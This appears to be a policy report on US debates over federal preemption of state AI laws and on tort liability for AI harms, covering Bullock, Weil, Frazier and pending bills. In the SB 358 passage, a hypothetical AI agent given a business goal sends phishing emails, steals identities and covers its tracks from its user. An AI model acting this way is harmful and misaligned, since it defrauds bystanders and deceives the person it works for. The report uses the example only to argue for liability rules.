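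The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to argue that some state laws force companies to deceive consumers, which federal law prohibits. The main target was Colorado's AI Act, on the theory that companies could avoid discriminatory results only by making their models produce false ones. Bullock thought Colorado's law was bad, but pointed out that it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false output. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also thought the administration's theories could face significant obstacles in court.

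Bullock thought the threat to grants was more likely to change what states do. Trump told Commerce to deny states with "onerous" AI laws any BEAD money not meant for building networks. Estimates put that money at more than $21 billion. The final drafts of the moratorium would have put only states that accepted new money at risk, whereas the order could affect any state. Trump also told agencies to look for other grants they could withhold. The Center for American Progress warned that these could be worth billions of dollars, but Bullock expected agencies to be unable to withhold most of them.

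It was unclear whether the administration could legally withhold the broadband money. In November a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled for states in a comparable case over the Transportation Department's requirement that grant recipients help enforce immigration law. Trump's order claimed that a patchwork of AI laws would undermine broadband projects, which Bullock called "a hard argument to take seriously". But his further research found two obstacles for states. The broadband statute exempts these funding decisions from the usual rules against arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can essentially overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock still gave states "at least a decent chance", but even a state that won might wait years for its money.

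Wealthy states such as California and New York can withstand that wait better than small rural ones. The order therefore puts the most pressure on poorer, often Republican states, although the laws the White House most wanted to stop were in other states.

The signed order was milder than the draft in some respects. Officials removed criticism of California's frontier AI law and a dismissive reference to the "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. Bullock had considered it "virtually certain" that the administration would target California's law, but now considered it "merely probable". Trump also exempted child safety laws, but only from the proposal his advisers would send to Congress, so the task force could still sue over them.

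Colorado gave the administration an early success. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's AI Act. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the original law's legality, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Polis had criticized the original for some time and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it, so Colorado was an easy target. A suit against California or New York would test the legal theories better.

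On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Bullock had written that a policy statement generally cannot preempt anything by itself, although companies might rely on it in court.

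### Exchanging preemption for federal rules

Bullock supports some preemption and thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. In *AI Federalism*, he proposed that Congress preempt narrow, well-understood categories of state law and adopt federal rules on the same subjects. For example, if Congress required developers to publish safety information and protected whistleblowers, it could preempt state laws on those two subjects but would have no reason to preempt state laws on self-driving cars.

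Bullock thought that if Congress wanted no regulation in some area, it should decide that deliberately. Supporters of the moratorium had mostly promised federal rules later, but he argued that Congress would have less reason to act once the state laws were gone. He also wanted preemption to expire, preferably after two years, because AI changes quickly.

Bullock started from a plan by Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had earlier worked in the Trump administration. Ball proposed mandatory transparency for developers. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years. Bullock praised Ball for defining the categories clearly, though he found the one on mental health too broad. Republicans also had a political reason to offer some kind of exchange, because outside a budget bill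 they needed at least seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Ball wrote that he had grown more doubtful about the political prospects of preemption since he left government.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations. It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating model development, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. It also wanted limits on developers' liability.

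Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something closer to the exchange Bullock had in mind. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, would require frontier developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo independent audits. For three years, it would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

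Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, but thought the bill as written would do more harm than good because it preempted too much. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court had held that California could not ban the sale of meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state safety law for chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

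Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement law and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried more about laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when more capable models may create risks that legislators do not yet take seriously.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply published on Substack, disputes his analysis and raises the concern that Congress would find it even harder to make a deal if the parties disagreed about what was on offer. ICLE also thinks that opponents exaggerate the danger. Its survey of state AI bills concluded that fears of losing most state AI law "do not match" what states are enacting. But ICLE agreed with Bullock that substance matters more than labels, and that a rule about using AI can in practice force developers to redesign their models. How many laws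 would survive therefore depends partly on how courts treat such rules, which a survey of bills cannot predict.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan dealt with much of this problem in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would set national standards in those three areas. This is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had called "a very reasonable compromise".

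In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. This would let states keep responding to new risks, but it would deny companies much of what they want from preemption, because they would still have to follow the strictest states' rules. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to continue, although they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

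## Liability for harm caused by AI

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer under existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an intense bond with one of the chatbots. Garcia's claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The judge did not decide whether the companies were liable. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, saw the ruling as a possible sign of more such suits.

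Congress and the states could shield AI companies from these suits or make the suits easier to win. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several pieces for LawAI, wants them to be easier to win.

### Why Weil and Arnold favor liability

On 8 April 2025, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) sent California's working group their comments on its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. They thought the group had said too little about liability. They noted that the opinions were their own, not LawAI's.

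Their main argument is that liability suits a field in which nobody knows how large the risks are. A regulation costs companies money at once, so legislators must first agree that the danger justifies the cost and know which precautions work. Liability costs a company roughly in proportion to the harm it causes or expects to cause. The company chooses its own precautions, and a court judges the case afterwards, when it knows what happened.

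Weil and Arnold accepted that too many lawsuits could be a problem. They would let developers, business customers and users decide by contract who pays for harm, except when the victim is a bystander outside the contract. They worried least about excessive lawsuits over extreme risks, because disasters are rare and easy to recognize. They worried more about fields like health care, where patients often come to harm even when everyone takes proper care.

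Weil and Arnold compared liability to a carbon price. The working group had suggested that outside risk assessments could have rewarded energy companies for behaving responsibly. Weil and Arnold replied that climate science had been clear for decades without changing those companies' incentives, whereas a price on emissions would have changed them. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI system well enough to tax it in advance, so they would make developers pay for harm after it occurs. They expected courts could usually trace harm to a particular AI system, which is much harder with emissions.

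Weil took the argument further that June in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could soon threaten human survival. A legislature has to take some view on this before it can decide how strict a rule should be, but a court can start from an actual injury. The disagreement still matters because companies guard against the lawsuits they expect. Managers who consider a disaster almost impossible will spend little on preventing it, however much liability they would face.

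Weil also thinks that negligence law is too narrow. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for others. He expects courts to consider whether AI companies followed well-established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system at all. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The company then has a reason to take any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, including precautions that no court would have required.

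Bystanders need this protection most because, unlike dissatisfied users, they cannot influence an AI company by switching to a competitor.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply a narrow form of strict liability. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not notice. Under existing state law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. For torts that depend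 on intent, a court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer from similar human conduct, and the developer could try to rebut this.

This comparison with humans may become harder to make. According to a post on the LawAI blog, AI agents may soon copy themselves, erase their own memories and deal with hundreds of people at once, and jurors might struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The post recommends placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, so that courts could hold companies responsible for their agents much as they hold employers responsible for their employees. Employers are liable in this way only when an employee commits a tort, and AI agents currently have no legal duties to breach.

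### Insurance and safe harbors

A company can pay for harm only up to the value of its assets and insurance, which weakens liability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and its developer would be liable for all of it. The expected harm is $50 million. A $10 million precaution that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $25 million, so it would be well worth its cost to society.

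Now suppose the developer can pay at most $1 billion before it goes bankrupt. It expects to pay $10 million (1% of $1 billion) without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution would save the company only $5 million, so it skips it. If the disaster happens, the victims bear the remaining $4 billion. The precaution would be worthwhile only to a company that could pay more than $2 billion.

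Compulsory insurance could change this decision. If the law required cover for the full $5 billion, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would be $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it, so the company would spend $10 million to save $25 million. However, the insurer would have to estimate the risk correctly, check that the company had taken the precaution, and have enough money to pay claims. The required cover would also have to be large, because an extra $500 million on top of the company's own $1 billion would raise its saving to only $7.5 million, less than the precaution costs.

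Weil has proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a summary of his talk on the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* page. In their California comments, Weil and Arnold stressed that insurance depends on liability, whereas the working group had implied that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of their risks. A company that does not expect to lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure against. In the example above, a law that shielded the company from all claims would reduce the insurer's expected payout to zero with or without the precaution, so taking the precaution would not lower the company's premium.

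A safe harbor gives this kind of protection to companies that meet certain conditions. California's SB 813 proposed to protect developers that complied with third-party standards. Weil and Arnold considered safe harbors risky while nobody knows how dangerous AI is or which safety measures work. A developer that earned protection by publishing reports and submitting to outside tests would have much less reason to do anything more. They also thought that removing tort liability in return for such light requirements would be historically unusual. Even without a safe harbor, a company can cite good safety practices in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

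Full liability has a drawback that safe harbors might reduce. In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan argued that the threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks they do not yet understand, because a worrying test result can later become evidence against the company. He did not think courts or legislatures could adequately fix this by adjusting liability rules. Mandatory testing and disclosure would help, because a company could no longer avoid creating the evidence. Weil and Arnold also wanted such requirements, but in addition to liability.

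### The limits that Weil concedes

Weil believes liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance, but he listed its main weaknesses in *The limits of liability* (2024). One is that it does little to encourage safety research. Once a company publishes a useful finding, its competitors can use it for free, so companies do less of this research than society needs. Weil suggested prizes and public subsidies to encourage more of it.

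Some harms are also too diffuse for a lawsuit, such as the effect of AI-generated misinformation on an election. Others result from too long a chain of causes. If one laboratory publishes details that help its rivals catch up, the leading developers may hurry and take less care, but a court could not sensibly hold the first laboratory responsible for the resulting harm.

Liability is harder to apply to the largest disasters, because no company or insurer could pay for them. Weil proposes punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. After a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would make the company pay for the larger risk it had taken. Weil concedes that this fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. This is a serious limitation, because he and Arnold consider the case for liability particularly strong for extreme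 risks.

A strict law might also drive developers abroad, where victims could struggle to collect the damages a court had awarded them. Weil thought treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments could help. Finally, governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials care more about political consequences than financial ones. Liability would therefore have little effect on government uses of AI, or on a laboratory that the government had taken over.

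Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that limits like these mean tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He sees the central problem as developers imposing risks on others, which he argues liability addresses directly. California has since chosen reporting rules over liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have assigned liability to AI companies, and a year later he signed the state's current law, as Schwarcz and Wolff noted on LawAI's blog in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

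### Frazier's objections

In his AI Frontiers essay, Frazier accepted that tort law had adapted well to earlier technologies and that suits like Garcia's were justified. But he thought it premature to rely heavily on tort law for AI, because safety practices are still changing and judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways. He argued that state attorneys general also lack this expertise, and that there are too few qualified auditors to check whether companies comply with the more demanding state proposals.

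Frazier shared the common worry that differing state laws burden small developers most, and added that each new law would bring its own unsettled terms, such as "unreasonable risk." He also feared that companies would produce paperwork instead of improving safety. He wanted Congress to prevent fifty different sets of rules, and Congress was then considering the moratorium on state AI laws.

Weil wrote *The Case for AI Liability* partly as a reply. He agreed that governments know little about managing AI risks, but saw this as a reason to prefer liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions. He pointed out that the basic principles of negligence are much the same in every state. Under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm it caused, so there would be no compliance steps that could differ between states. Weil was open to federal liability rules, but he objected to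 a moratorium that would remove state rules without replacing them.

This answers the worry about paperwork well, but it does less for small developers. A start-up could face the same damages as a large company but have far less money to pay them, and compulsory insurance would add to its costs. Courts would still need technical evidence to decide whether an AI system had caused an injury.

Lyons (2025) made a narrower objection in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. He argued that general rules on harmful conduct should apply to AI, and that special penalties for using it would deter adoption and favor firms with more resources. Under his approach, Garcia could still sue, but Rhode Island should not pass SB 358.

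### What the Action Plan covers

The word "liability" appears only twice in the three parts of the Action Plan, once in the name of an environmental statute and once in a recommendation about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The White House wanted a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden for any that relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted a review of the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, to change or cancel any that unduly burdened such innovation.

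The recommendation concerns government enforcement of consumer protection law and does not affect lawsuits by injured people. The Plan contains no proposals on negligence, strict liability, safe harbors or insurance, and the White House could not have rewritten tort law through a plan, because most tort law is state law. The International Center for Law & Economics regretted that the Plan also took no position on copyright, which left developers facing unpredictable liability for the material they use in training. Bullock's list of ten highlights mentions neither liability nor the FTC review.

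Two other parts of the Plan could affect liability indirectly. If CAISI and other agencies develop widely accepted tests and standards, courts may consult those tests and standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care. An agency might also try to treat a liability law like the one proposed in Rhode Island as one of the "burdensome" regulations that could cost a state federal money.

The FTC first acted on the Plan on 22 December 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. The order had banned Rytr from offering services that probably helped users write false or misleading product reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC had relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for giving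 others the means to deceive. The law firm Reed Smith noted that dissenting commissioners had rejected using this theory against Rytr.

The FTC reversed the order after finding that the alleged facts did not show a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. It said that it should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Tort cases raise a similar question about how far a toolmaker should be responsible for what its users do. But the FTC's decision does not bind the courts that hear them, and later commissioners could return to the earlier approach.

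### Proposals in Congress in 2026

The White House went beyond the Plan in March 2026, when it asked Congress to limit developers' liability. By September, Senate negotiators were considering new obligations for developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies with the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

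The senators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear whether injured people could sue a company for breaching the new duty, or whether they could still bring claims under state tort law. Victims would be worse off than they are now if the bill displaced state claims and allowed only the government to enforce the duty.

In October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After the November elections, Democrats were preparing AI legislation for January that might clarify when companies are responsible for harm, though EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, did not identify a specific bill. To become law, such a bill would need either Trump's signature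 or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
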